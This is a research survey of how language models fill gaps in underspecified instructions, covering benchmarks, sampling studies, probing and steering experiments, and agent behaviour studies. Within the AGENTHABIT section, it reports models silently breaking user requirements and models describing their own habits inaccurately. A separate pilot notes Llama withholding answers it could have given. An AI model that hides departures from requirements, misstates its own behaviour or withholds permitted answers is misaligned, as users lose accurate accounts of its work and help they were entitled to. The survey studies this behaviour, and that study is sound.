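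Changes of intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50% in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The ICI was higher for the larger models, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma came close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so the two smallest had the higher MVS. Llama 70B had the highest IS in health and transport, and Gemma 27B had the highest in the other three areas. The experiment didn't include reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

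A high ICI doesn't rule out defaults. Suppose the tax question names no country, and the model assumes the United States for all ten wordings and all twelve incomes. Its answers would vary with the income but not the wording, so it would score well even though it filled in the country by default every time. The experiment varied only details stated in the prompt, so it mainly tested whether models respond to what users say. A test of how models fill gaps would need intents that differ in something the prompt leaves to the context.

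Sensitivity also requires only that the answers differ, so a model that estimated lower tax for higher incomes would satisfy it. Kunievsky and Evans intend their measure to complement accuracy tests. Wording can be evidence about the user, so if a paraphrase replaces "holiday" with "vacation", a model might reasonably change its estimate of where the user lives, but this would raise its AS. The researchers accept that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly. Since every model answered the same paraphrases, the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

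### Delete details from a full specification

Many benchmarks start with a complete instruction, remove a detail or make it vague, and score the result against the original. *AM-Bench* does this with instructions to agents. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does it with 1,304 programming tasks in a benchmark called Orchid. One original task is to multiply the odd digits of a number. The vague version says only to "return the product of the digits". For 3526, the answer to the original task is 15, while the product of all the digits is 180.

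A model that returns 180 has done what the sentence asks. Nothing in the vague version points to odd digits, so a model could not recover them by reasoning about the user. A model that returned 15 might well have memorised the original task, which comes from a widely used public benchmark. Yang, Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4's performance fell by more than 30% on ambiguous tasks, but part of any such drop is due to missing information rather than the model's ability to infer intent.

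Deleting a detail from an instruction can test whether a model infers intent, provided the model can still find evidence for that detail. In the digits task, a worked example in which 3526 gives 15 would be enough evidence. The researcher could then replace it with one in which 3526 gives 180 and see whether the program changes. Mitsui does not use a correct answer. Both reference programs count as acceptable until a person chooses between them, and running the model's program shows which one it matches.

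### Sample repeatedly and compare behaviour

Repeating a request shows how firmly a model has settled on one value. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, generate programs one at a time from the same description, run them on the same inputs, and stop as soon as two behave differently. If *k* programs all behave alike, and

*k* ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε),

then they can be confident, at level 1 − δ, that the chance of the next program behaving differently is at most ε. For 95% confidence and an ε of 10%, this takes 29 programs.

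Sampling a model repeatedly helps show whether a value came from the user's intent or from a default only when the researcher compares samples from different contexts. Samples can agree because the model has a strong default or because the context makes the answer obvious. Richter and Papadakis call agreement semantic collapse when the instruction allows several readings, and the samples alone don't show whether the model settled on the reading the user meant. Varied samples aren't evidence of inference either, since a model that booked the refundable rate in a random 70% of runs for every traveller would still be following a default.

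*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) uses the probabilities that models assign to text instead of sampled outputs. Its dataset, DUST, pairs 2,123 underspecified English sentences with more specific versions, such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". The first test was whether a model assigned a higher probability to a text that labelled the two sentences correctly than to one with the labels swapped. Mistral 7B did so in 74% of cases, Llama 2 7B in 65% and GPT-2 XL in 53%.

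They then tested how models interpret such sentences, using a smaller set. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", a model should find the continuations "Andrei had a telescope" and "Danny had a telescope" about equally probable, but it should strongly favor one of them after a sentence that makes clear who had the telescope. None of the six models had significantly weaker preferences after the underspecified sentences than after the clear ones.

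Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models may have given the ambiguous sentences a default reading. But the models also struggled with the clear sentences, favouring the right continuation in at most 69% of cases, so the result could equally mean that they misunderstood those. People also have default readings of ambiguous sentences. The researchers tested both readings of each sentence and expected the effect of these defaults to cancel out, but they measured the absolute difference between the two continuations, which a preference in either direction would increase.

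Newer models haven't clearly improved at detecting ambiguity. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma 3 and Qwen models which of two Chinese sentences was more ambiguous. On the researchers' own dataset, the models were right 51% to 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models had to answer with a single digit, and most did better when they could reason first.

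The same study found more signs of uncertainty than DUST had. Qwen models translated each sentence into English 50 times, and the researchers measured the spread of meanings by entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of translations with meaning *i*. Every model's translations varied more for ambiguous sentences. Models trained further to follow instructions varied much less than the base versions. For example, one phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B gave the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%, while the instruction-trained version always gave the first. The instruction-trained Qwen3-14B always gave the second. The models had no context, so neither choice can have come from evidence about a user.

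### Read the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain more information about a user than its replies show. Researchers test this by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a particular piece of information in that activity. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages that end in identical words, with someone presenting something they made, such as a birdhouse. An earlier sentence shows whether the person wants recognition or criticism. The probe reads the model's activity just before the model replies.

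Such a probe might only detect traces of particular words, such as "flaws" in the earlier sentence, so Kwon tested it on phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that used only the words in the message was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 100% at its best layer. In a further check, both kinds of message contained an explicit request, in case the probe was only detecting requests.

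A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that its reply depends on it. A model could register that a traveller's dates might change and still book the refundable rate only because it always does. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) tests for dependence by altering the activity that carries the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *FinInteract* (2026) reads the type of ambiguity in financial questions from models' activity, but doesn't establish whether their behaviour depends on that information. Outside researchers can't use either method on most commercial models because the companies don't give them access to the internal activity.

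### Keywords, answer keys and judges

Even a large shift in the right direction may be a reaction to a keyword. In the hotel example, the model might have learned that "might change" tends to go with refundable bookings. We can check this with a third context in which a colleague's dates might change but the traveller's own are fixed. A system that had worked out what the traveller wants would book the cheap rate. In one DRInQ scene, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request for less noise, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Arai and Ren attribute the model's interpretation to the weight it gave to "sheepish".

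The answer that a benchmark counts as intended may be arbitrary. GPT-4o wrote the DRInQ scenes and their intended meanings. Arai and Ren kept 819 items on which at least four of five human annotators agreed, favouring difficult ones. In a third of these, the annotators agreed on a different meaning from GPT-4o's. A model that read those scenes as people do would have been marked wrong if GPT-4o's meanings had been the answer key, so the researchers used the annotators' choice. That works where people agree, but many gaps have no single answer that most users would want. For those, it is better to compare the model's answers with the proportions of people who want each value, as in the hotel example.

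Simulated users have a related flaw. Mitsui points out that the evaluation of TiCoder, a system that asks programmers to approve or reject tests, used the benchmark's hidden reference program in place of the user. That program provides an answer to every question, including those a real user may never have considered until asked, such as whether a sequence should count from zero.

Automatic judges also make mistakes. Kwon tested two of them on whether each of 60 replies gave unsolicited feedback, and compared their answers with the majority view of three people. The judge that looked for typical phrases agreed with the majority 88% of the time. The judge that compared overall meaning agreed less often and tended to miss advice in warmly worded replies.

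If a judge misclassifies a share *q* of replies in both contexts, the measured shift is

(1 − 2*q*) × the true shift.

With an error rate of 12%, a true shift of 80 points would appear as about 61, so the model would seem to rely on its default more than it does. Errors that differ between contexts can instead make a model that does the same thing every time appear to adapt. This can happen if the judge knows the context and counts ambiguous replies as fitting it. Showing the judge only the reply prevents this.

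## What do models fill in when an instruction leaves something out?

When an instruction leaves something out, language models mostly supply what would suit most similar requests. They often get the format of a reply right without being told, but they tend to miss details that matter only to some users, such as a visa warning for someone travelling abroad. The most detailed evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who left requirements out of prompts and counted how often models met them anyway.

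### Requirements that models meet without being told

The experiment covered three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each task had 20 requirements. Of the 60 in total, 21 came from existing prompts, 14 from brainstorming by GPT-4o, and 25 from an analysis of smaller models' mistakes. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements and left out the other 10. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts.

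Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini then answered 100 requests per task under each prompt. A script or another language model checked the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 95.6% of the language model's verdicts in a sample. A model counted as having "guessed" a requirement if at least 98% of its replies met it when the prompt didn't mention it. This happened in 41.1% of cases. The table sorts the same 60 requirements in three ways.

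| Kind of requirement | Number | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 36 | 53.2% |
| Conditional (applies to some requests) | 24 | 22.9% |
| From existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From smaller models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |

A format requirement, such as opening with a short summary, applies to every reply, so a model can meet it by doing the same thing every time. A conditional requirement, such as warning about the weather when it could disrupt an activity, depends on the request. The checkers passed any reply where a conditional requirement didn't apply. If a requirement applied to only one request in five, a model that ignored it would still have scored 80%. Even so, models reached 98% in only 22.9% of the conditional cases.

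This pattern is what we would expect if models relied mostly on defaults, although the experiment couldn't separate defaults from inference. The gap between 70.7% and 22.9% is also less reliable than it looks, because only five requirements concerned format, and 21 of the 24 conditional ones came from brainstorming or from smaller models' mistakes. Requirements drawn from models' past mistakes are bound to be hard. In a statistical analysis that also accounted for where requirements came from, conditional ones still scored about nine points lower than the rest.

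The overall figure of 41.1% therefore depends heavily on which requirements are on the list. Developers' own prompts contained many requirements that models met even when the prompt left them out, so a list drawn only from developers' prompts would have made the models look much better.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt contained, the share of replies that met an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. For instance, whether a model gave safety advice to solo travellers depended strongly on what else the developer had written, even though the travellers' requests were the same under every prompt.

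Updating the model had a similar effect. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who relied on skimmable descriptions would have got them less often, even with the same prompt.

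Such failures are hard to catch by reading a few replies. Suppose a requirement matters for one request in five and the model breaks it half the time. Then 10% of replies show the problem, and a developer has to read 29 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### The cost of stating everything

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, so writing down every requirement is only a partial remedy. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. The drop was much larger for some requirements. GPT-4o's compliance with the requirement to use analogies and examples in code explanations fell by 81.3 points.

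Some requirements conflict. For example, a code explanation that describes error handling in full is harder for a beginner to follow. Yang and colleagues found clear conflicts in 11.4% of requirement pairs, but models also did worse on many requirements that had no obvious conflict.

Crowding the prompt with requirements lowered GPT-4o's performance by about 14 points. Leaving a requirement out lowered performance by an average of 22.6 points across the three models in the main experiment. Omission therefore helps mainly when the model already meets the requirement by default, and developers need a way to identify those requirements.

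The researchers built a search procedure that chooses which requirements to state in the prompt. It tries different combinations, checks the replies against all 20 requirements, stated or not, and uses the results to choose the next combination. On Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the average score by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The search dropped format requirements most often. A second procedure rewrote the whole prompt using the same checks and gained 5.8 points.

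Choosing which requirements to state raised the score for product descriptions from 83.5% to 92.2%, but raised the score for travel advice only from 80.3% to 81.0%. Both procedures also need a list of requirements to check against, so neither can help with a requirement the developer never thought of.

### Do newer models behave differently?

The main experiment tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, which are now several generations old. The closest thing to a replication is Yang and colleagues' own appendix, which adds health advice and lesson planning. Models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements on these tasks, but the other patterns were similar, including with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also no longer new. The only reasoning model in the main experiment, o3-mini, guessed the most, at 44.7%, so current models may well guess more.

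Experiments from late 2026 test narrower questions, but they suggest that models still tend to fill a gap and continue. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions shortened to leave out what they were about. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and the shortened question. It got only the full version right in 97 of these and only the shortened version right in 20, so shortening the questions raised the error rate by about 16 percentage points.

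To find out where research agents get the details they fill in, Wen and colleagues traced each word of an agent's search queries to the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document, and attributed any remaining words to what the model had learned in training. When the question lacked details, the searches drew less on the question and more on the model's knowledge. Part of this shift is automatic, since a question with fewer specific words offers fewer words to reuse. But the agents could have drawn more on the documents they retrieved, and they didn't.

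The agents' citations were about as good as they had been for complete questions. An agent can therefore support every claim with a suitable source and still answer a question the user didn't mean to ask.

How agents respond also depends on what the instruction leaves out. In the AM-Bench experiments, Huang and colleagues found that task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was vague or missing, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were vague or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the original constraints fell by 73.0 points. An agent can't be expected to obey a rule that nobody gave it, so the drop in compliance is little evidence of poor judgement. Unlike a missing goal, which can stop the work, a missing constraint gives the agent no obvious reason to pause.

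### Settling on one reading

A programmer asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. For the list 3, 7.5 and "pear", the answer could be 7.5 (the largest number) or 3 (the largest whole number). Richter and Papadakis found this task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number of either kind every time they asked, but the benchmark's hidden tests required the largest whole number.

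Several research groups had assumed that when a gap like this allows two readings of a description, a model would produce programs of both kinds. Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption with the clustering algorithm from the previous section. They sampled programs from the model, ran each new one on the same test inputs, and grouped programs whose outputs all matched, stopping as soon as a second group appeared. If ten programs all fell into one group, they counted the task as a semantic collapse.

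A model that has written ten matching programs might still write a different one. By the formula in the previous section, ten matches show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a different eleventh program is at most about 26%.

A collapse is benign if the one behaviour is what the user intended, and detrimental if it isn't. The samples alone don't show which kind occurred, so Richter and Papadakis used the benchmarks' tests to find out. They tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks and on rewritten versions with deliberate gaps. The rewritten versions came from two earlier studies that Papadakis co-wrote. The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-4.1-mini had a detrimental collapse.

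| Benchmark | Type of rewriting | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| MBPP | Ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP | Incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP | Contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across the three models, the rates on the original tasks were about 3% or more for HumanEval, 10% to 16% for MBPP and 18% to 32% for LiveCodeBench. On the rewritten versions of MBPP, they ranged from 23% to 55%.

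Gaps in the instructions made the programs 2.79 times as varied on average. But for between 50% and 73% of the rewritten MBPP tasks, all ten programs still behaved alike. Disagreement between samples is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but its absence does little to rule one out.

The descriptions were rewritten artificially, but the tests still checked for the behaviour that the originals had asked for. A model could follow the rewritten text faithfully and fail, as with the deleted word "odd" in the digits task from Orchid. No program can satisfy everything in a contradictory description. The higher rates are therefore best read as a measure of how often a user would receive a consistent answer that differs from what they wanted, with no sign that another reading existed. They don't measure how well the models understood the text.

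On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, the rewriting lowered the models' success on a single attempt by less than three percentage points. Competition problems usually come with sample inputs and outputs, which can supply what the rewritten text leaves out. The problems are also hard, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times counts as collapsed even if the description is clear, so much of the 32.4% collapse rate on the original problems may have nothing to do with gaps in their descriptions.

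Vaguer wording can even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Papadakis and colleagues, 2026) identified 47 LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after the description became less precise, and on which no model got worse. Akli and colleagues think details in the original wording had misled the models. Their LiveCodeBench set had more than a thousand problems, so these 47 can explain only a small part of the weak effect.

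### Why comparing samples doesn't reveal the gap

Some systems ask the user a question when their candidate answers disagree. ClarifyGPT, for example, generates several programs, groups them by behaviour and asks about the difference if there is more than one group. For the mixed list, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs would all fall into one group, so the system would return the largest number without asking.

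Richter and Papadakis simulated this procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and an artificial user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the model's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions. In 23.0% of tasks, the first programs all behaved in the same wrong way, so the system asked no questions.

Asking didn't always help either, because the questions came from differences between the programs the model had written. If two programs shared the same misreading and differed only on how to treat an empty list, the system asked about empty lists. The reported rate of detrimental collapse rose to 48.7% by the end of these conversations. But the procedure ends when the programs agree, so every remaining failure counts as a collapse, and the final rate is just the share of tasks that failed.

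Drawing more samples catches some of these cases but costs more. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, going from 10 samples to 25 reduced detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that reducing the chance of missing another reading to 1% would take 300 samples per task, which would cost more than $391 for one pass through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra samples help only if the model sometimes produces the other reading.

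Comparing different models may reveal more. Mitsui cites a result from Orchid: when the description was ambiguous, two programs from the same model gave different outputs on 28% of inputs, while programs from two different models did so on 57%. Some of that difference must come from one model being more capable than the other. But it also suggests that models have different defaults, so using a second model can expose a gap in the description that the first fills the same way every time.

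### Which models state their assumptions

A user can easily correct a wrong default if the model mentions it. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handle this on 86 everyday tasks in areas such as travel planning and personal finance. Each model did every task three times and could search the web, run code and question a simulated user, who withheld some relevant facts until asked.

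A judge model then labelled 23 aspects of each run. One label recorded how the agent handled the first missing fact that could change the result. The agent could ask and wait, answer while also asking, state an assumption, make one silently, or leave out the affected part without explanation.

Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, although their smaller versions did so less. Qwen and Google's models more often filled the gap without stating their assumptions. When a user's requirements couldn't all be met, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while Qwen and especially Google's models more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear.

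These labels involve some judgement, so small differences between models mean little. Three human annotators agreed unanimously on only 47.3% of labels across all 23 aspects, though the judge model matched the majority view in 83.5% of the cases that had one. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its behaviour either, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently overall.

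A model's description of how it handles gaps can differ from what it does. When 14 of the models answered a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, 62.1% of their answers were that they state their assumptions and proceed, but they did so in 35.5% of the relevant cases.

Song and colleagues also tried to change these habits in two Gemma 4 models. For each aspect of behaviour, they told the model to do whatever it normally did least. The effects varied widely. Telling the smaller model to use emoji and other symbols throughout raised this behaviour from 3.2% to 96.5%. Telling the models to ask the user questions both before and after the first answer raised that behaviour from about 6% to 53% in the larger model and to 62% in the smaller one.

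When information was missing, the models' rarest behaviour was to leave out the affected part without saying so. Telling them to do this raised the rate from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and had no effect in the smaller one. The models were not told to state their assumptions, so these results don't show that getting them to do so is hard.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on records of Claude Opus 5 doing the same 86 tasks. They then measured its similarity to Opus on 17 new tasks, using a scale where 1 means identical behaviour. Overall similarity hardly changed, going from 0.604 to 0.601 with one training method and to 0.607 with another. Gemma's handling of missing information became less like Opus's under both methods, though neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The training was brief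 and used a few hundred recorded runs, so the result is weak evidence about what longer or more targeted training could achieve.

### What one added instruction changed

An instruction had a much larger effect in a November pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026). The study gave models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a prospective student might ask about tuition, living costs and part-time work when the material mentions only tuition. Each model answered all 30 cases five times.

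Mohammadi first told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that the text provided was their reference material. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Mohammadi then added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the models to say so when it didn't cover something. The rates fell to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama. A stricter judge model found more unsupported claims under both prompts, but the fall was just as clear, from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

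Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore tell which parts the material covered and leave the rest unanswered. It filled the gaps by default, but an instruction could change that. With the new instruction, it still answered every part that the material covered, while Llama became slightly overcautious and withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

The original prompt was itself underspecified because it didn't say whether the models could add their own knowledge. Doing so would often make a general travel assistant more useful, but a wrong figure from an immigration adviser could harm the user. The models answered as much as possible by default, and a short instruction from the developer was enough to replace this default. Other measurements of default behaviour may also depend on the prompt. For instance, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on only about 2% of vague queries, but its prompt didn't encourage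 questions.

The added instruction replaced one general rule, to answer everything, with another, to stay within the material. It didn't make either model better at working out what a user wanted. These gaps were also unusually easy to find because the model could compare each part of the question with a short text. Nothing in the mixed-list task marks the gap this way. A programmer could ask the model to state every assumption, but it would still have to notice that "maximum value" has more than one reading.

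The pilot was small, and one person wrote the cases and checked the judges' labels by hand. He found that the remaining errors were mostly subtle exaggerations of the material. For example, if the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model asked whether bots are allowed might answer with a plain "no". That answer assumes, without telling the job seeker, that the site they have in mind is one of the many. Even with the added instruction, the stricter judge found additions of this general kind in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

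## Do models recognise intent and then fail to act on it?

Someone shows a chatbot a birdhouse they have just finished, says they are proud of it, and gets an offer of feedback. The model may have failed to infer that they wanted recognition, or it may have inferred this and still offered feedback, its default when someone shares something they made. The reply looks the same either way, but the first failure calls for more evidence about the user or a better ability to interpret it, while the second calls for a stronger link between what the model infers and what it writes.

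Two experiments from 2026 try to distinguish failing to recognise intent from failing to act on it. Kwon looked inside small open models for signs of what the user wanted and compared those signs with the models' replies. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) compared larger commercial models' stated trust in a speaker with how often they asked that speaker questions.

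### Praise or criticism for a birdhouse

Kwon's paired messages end in identical words. They cover 60 objects, with eight ways of inviting recognition and eight of inviting criticism. The probe made no errors on phrasings it hadn't seen in training for any of the six models, which come from four families and have up to 14 billion parameters. A classifier that used only the words in the messages did no better than guessing.

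A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. When Kwon let the probe rely on telltale words, it was already right 100% of the time at layer 6. The slower rise in the main experiment suggests that the model builds up the distinction as it processes the message, rather than just carrying the words forward.

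The probe also worked when the user never stated a wish. One version of the message mentioned that the object was a birthday present for the user's mother, and another that it was going in a portfolio. The probe distinguished the two versions 87% to 95% of the time, but the word classifier reached 65%, so differences in vocabulary explain some of the probe's accuracy.

To see whether the models acted on this information, Kwon counted how often they respected a wish for recognition. A reply did so if its opening offered no feedback or help. The table's last column shows the effect of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes.

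| Model | Wish respected normally | Wish respected with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the top three models clearly failed, and even their replies varied with the user's intent. They offered feedback in 35% to 43% of replies to people who wanted recognition, but in 68% to 80% of replies to people who asked for criticism. The difference is about 25 points for Llama and about 40 for the two Qwen models. Models following a pure default would show no difference, but the effect of intent was still much smaller than the perfect probe scores would allow.

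The standard was also strict. A model that said it would love to read someone's short story and give feedback counted as failing, though many writers would welcome the offer. Kwon doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always the right response.

### What steering does and doesn't show

A probe shows that information is present in a model, and steering is meant to show that the model could have used it. Kwon pushed the model's activity at one layer towards "recognition", along the direction the probe used to separate the two intents. On Qwen2.5-3B, a half-strength push raised the share of wishes the model respected from 65% to 82%, and a full-strength push raised it to 98%. Stronger pushes made the text incoherent.

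An explicit instruction in the prompt did almost as well, at 93%. But a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%. Kwon thinks the model treated the vague instruction as permission to help.

Steering could work simply by suppressing feedback, so Kwon applied the same push to messages that asked for blunt criticism. The share of replies with feedback fell from 68% to 42% in Llama, and from 77% to 7% and 80% to 12% in the two Qwen models. Kwon argues that the push strengthens the intent so much that it overrides the user's request and, as evidence, shows that the steering direction has little in common with one fitted to the feedback in the replies. Even so, a steered Qwen model now praises nearly everyone by default, whatever they asked for. A more convincing test would strengthen whichever intent the probe finds in each message and check whether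 replies to both kinds of user improve.

In a further test, the push had only a slightly larger effect than the best of 48 pushes of the same strength in random directions. On 24 messages, steering Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback in 14 more replies than steering it towards recognition. The best random direction produced a difference of 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15.

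In Qwen2.5-3B, steering had no clear effect at layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, and started to work at layer 28. The model seems to encode the intent several layers before using it, but Kwon concedes that the same ordering is common for information that models do act on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a related mismatch in three other models, where the best directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment were not the best for changing the output. A gap between reading and steering is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to act on intent it has recognised.

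The results are also narrow. Replies in the main test were only 40 tokens long, or about 30 words, and when Kwon let the smallest Qwen model write 100 tokens, it drifted back towards giving feedback despite the steering. In a separate test, the probe identified whether users wanted sympathy for a problem or a solution 71% to 86% of the time when they only implied it, but steering worked no better than random pushes. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model respected 78% of wishes for recognition without steering, so the failure may be less severe in larger models, although the smaller Mistral 7B did even better.

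Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models often answered problems that have no answer, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, even though a direction in their internal activity separated possible from impossible problems before they started writing. Pushing the activity along this direction made the models more or less likely to respond as if the problem were invalid, and random pushes did not. The direction had almost nothing in common with the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal that a problem is impossible, but that this signal isn't connected to declining to answer. Their experiment concerns facts about a problem rather than a user's wishes, but it makes Kwon's general explanation more plausible.

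### A speaker who leaves out too much

Researchers can inspect the internals of small open models, but for commercial models they have to rely on behaviour. Bila and colleagues designed a block-building game, Build What I Mean, to study that behaviour. A speaker describes a structure, and the model replies with the colour and position of every block. Some instructions omit a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asks for a stack of three red blocks and then a yellow stack beside it, without giving the yellow stack's height. Most builders would make it three blocks high to match.

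Each model works in turn with two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete, 6 omit a colour and 6 omit a number. Pia leaves something out only when the new blocks match the ones just built. Lisa's new blocks match in only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. What she does say is always accurate, but a builder can't reliably fill in what she omits from the previous blocks.

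Always copying the last colour and height therefore works every time with Pia but fails eight times out of twelve with Lisa. The model gets feedback after every attempt on whether it was right, so it has the evidence to cancel the inference for Lisa and keep it for Pia.

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which costs 5. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing is worth on average

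10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

A builder who asks and then builds correctly gets 10 − 5 = 5 points. Guessing is better only when

20*p* − 10 > 5, or *p* > 0.75

With Pia, copying the last blocks is always right, so *p* is 1 and a guess earns 10 points. With Lisa, *p* is one third and a guess loses 3.3 points on average. A builder who knew both speakers would never ask Pia a question and would ask Lisa about all 12 gaps. The table gives the total scores of three strategies, assuming the builder makes no other mistakes.

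| Strategy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Ask about every gap | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Never ask, always copy | 200 | 40 | 240 |

The models had to learn what each speaker was like, but this needn't take long. Suppose a builder knows there are two such speakers and thinks either is equally likely. Copying is then right with probability (1 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.67, so it should ask. If the answer matches the last blocks, the probability that the speaker is Pia rises to 0.75 and the probability that copying is right next time rises to 0.83, which is high enough to guess. If the answer doesn't match, the speaker must be Lisa. A real model doesn't know these are the only two possibilities and would reasonably want more evidence, but it gets 12 chances with each speaker.

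### Confidence that changed and questions that didn't

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. They ran two versions of the game. In one, the models couldn't ask questions and rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. In the other, they could ask questions and played for points.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
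| **Rating version** | | | |
| Copied when Pia left a gap | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Copied when Lisa left a gap | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| How much lower confidence was with Lisa | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| **Question version** | | | |
| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Structures built correctly | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

The confidence figures are differences on the four-point scale for incomplete instructions. When instructions were complete, the models were almost always right and almost fully confident with both speakers. GPT-5.1 therefore distinguished what Lisa said from what she left out, as did Gemini to a lesser extent, but Claude's confidence barely changed.

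Continued copying in the rating version should not count as a failure, because the models couldn't ask, and a guess that is right a third of the time may still be the best available. *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, an earlier study by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, found much the same behaviour in people. Its 96 participants had to work out which of three pictures a speaker meant. With a literal speaker, they mostly kept choosing the picture that a cooperative speaker would have meant, but with less confidence. That choice was still right in about two thirds of the ambiguous cases, so they had no reason to change it.

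In the question version, models should have treated the speakers differently, but they hardly did. GPT-5.1 showed the largest change in confidence in the rating version but asked almost no questions, even after it had repeatedly lost points because of Lisa's omissions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, although Pia's answers always matched the blocks it had just placed. Claude asked Lisa one more question than Pia on average. The averages and the reported total of 168 questions imply only four sessions per model, so Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34, a difference that could easily be chance.

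These habits lowered the models' scores. Based on average accuracy and the number of questions, GPT-5.1 would have scored about 184 points per session, Gemini 166 and Claude 225. All three are below the 240 points a flawless builder would get by always copying and never asking. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because it lost so many points for asking questions.

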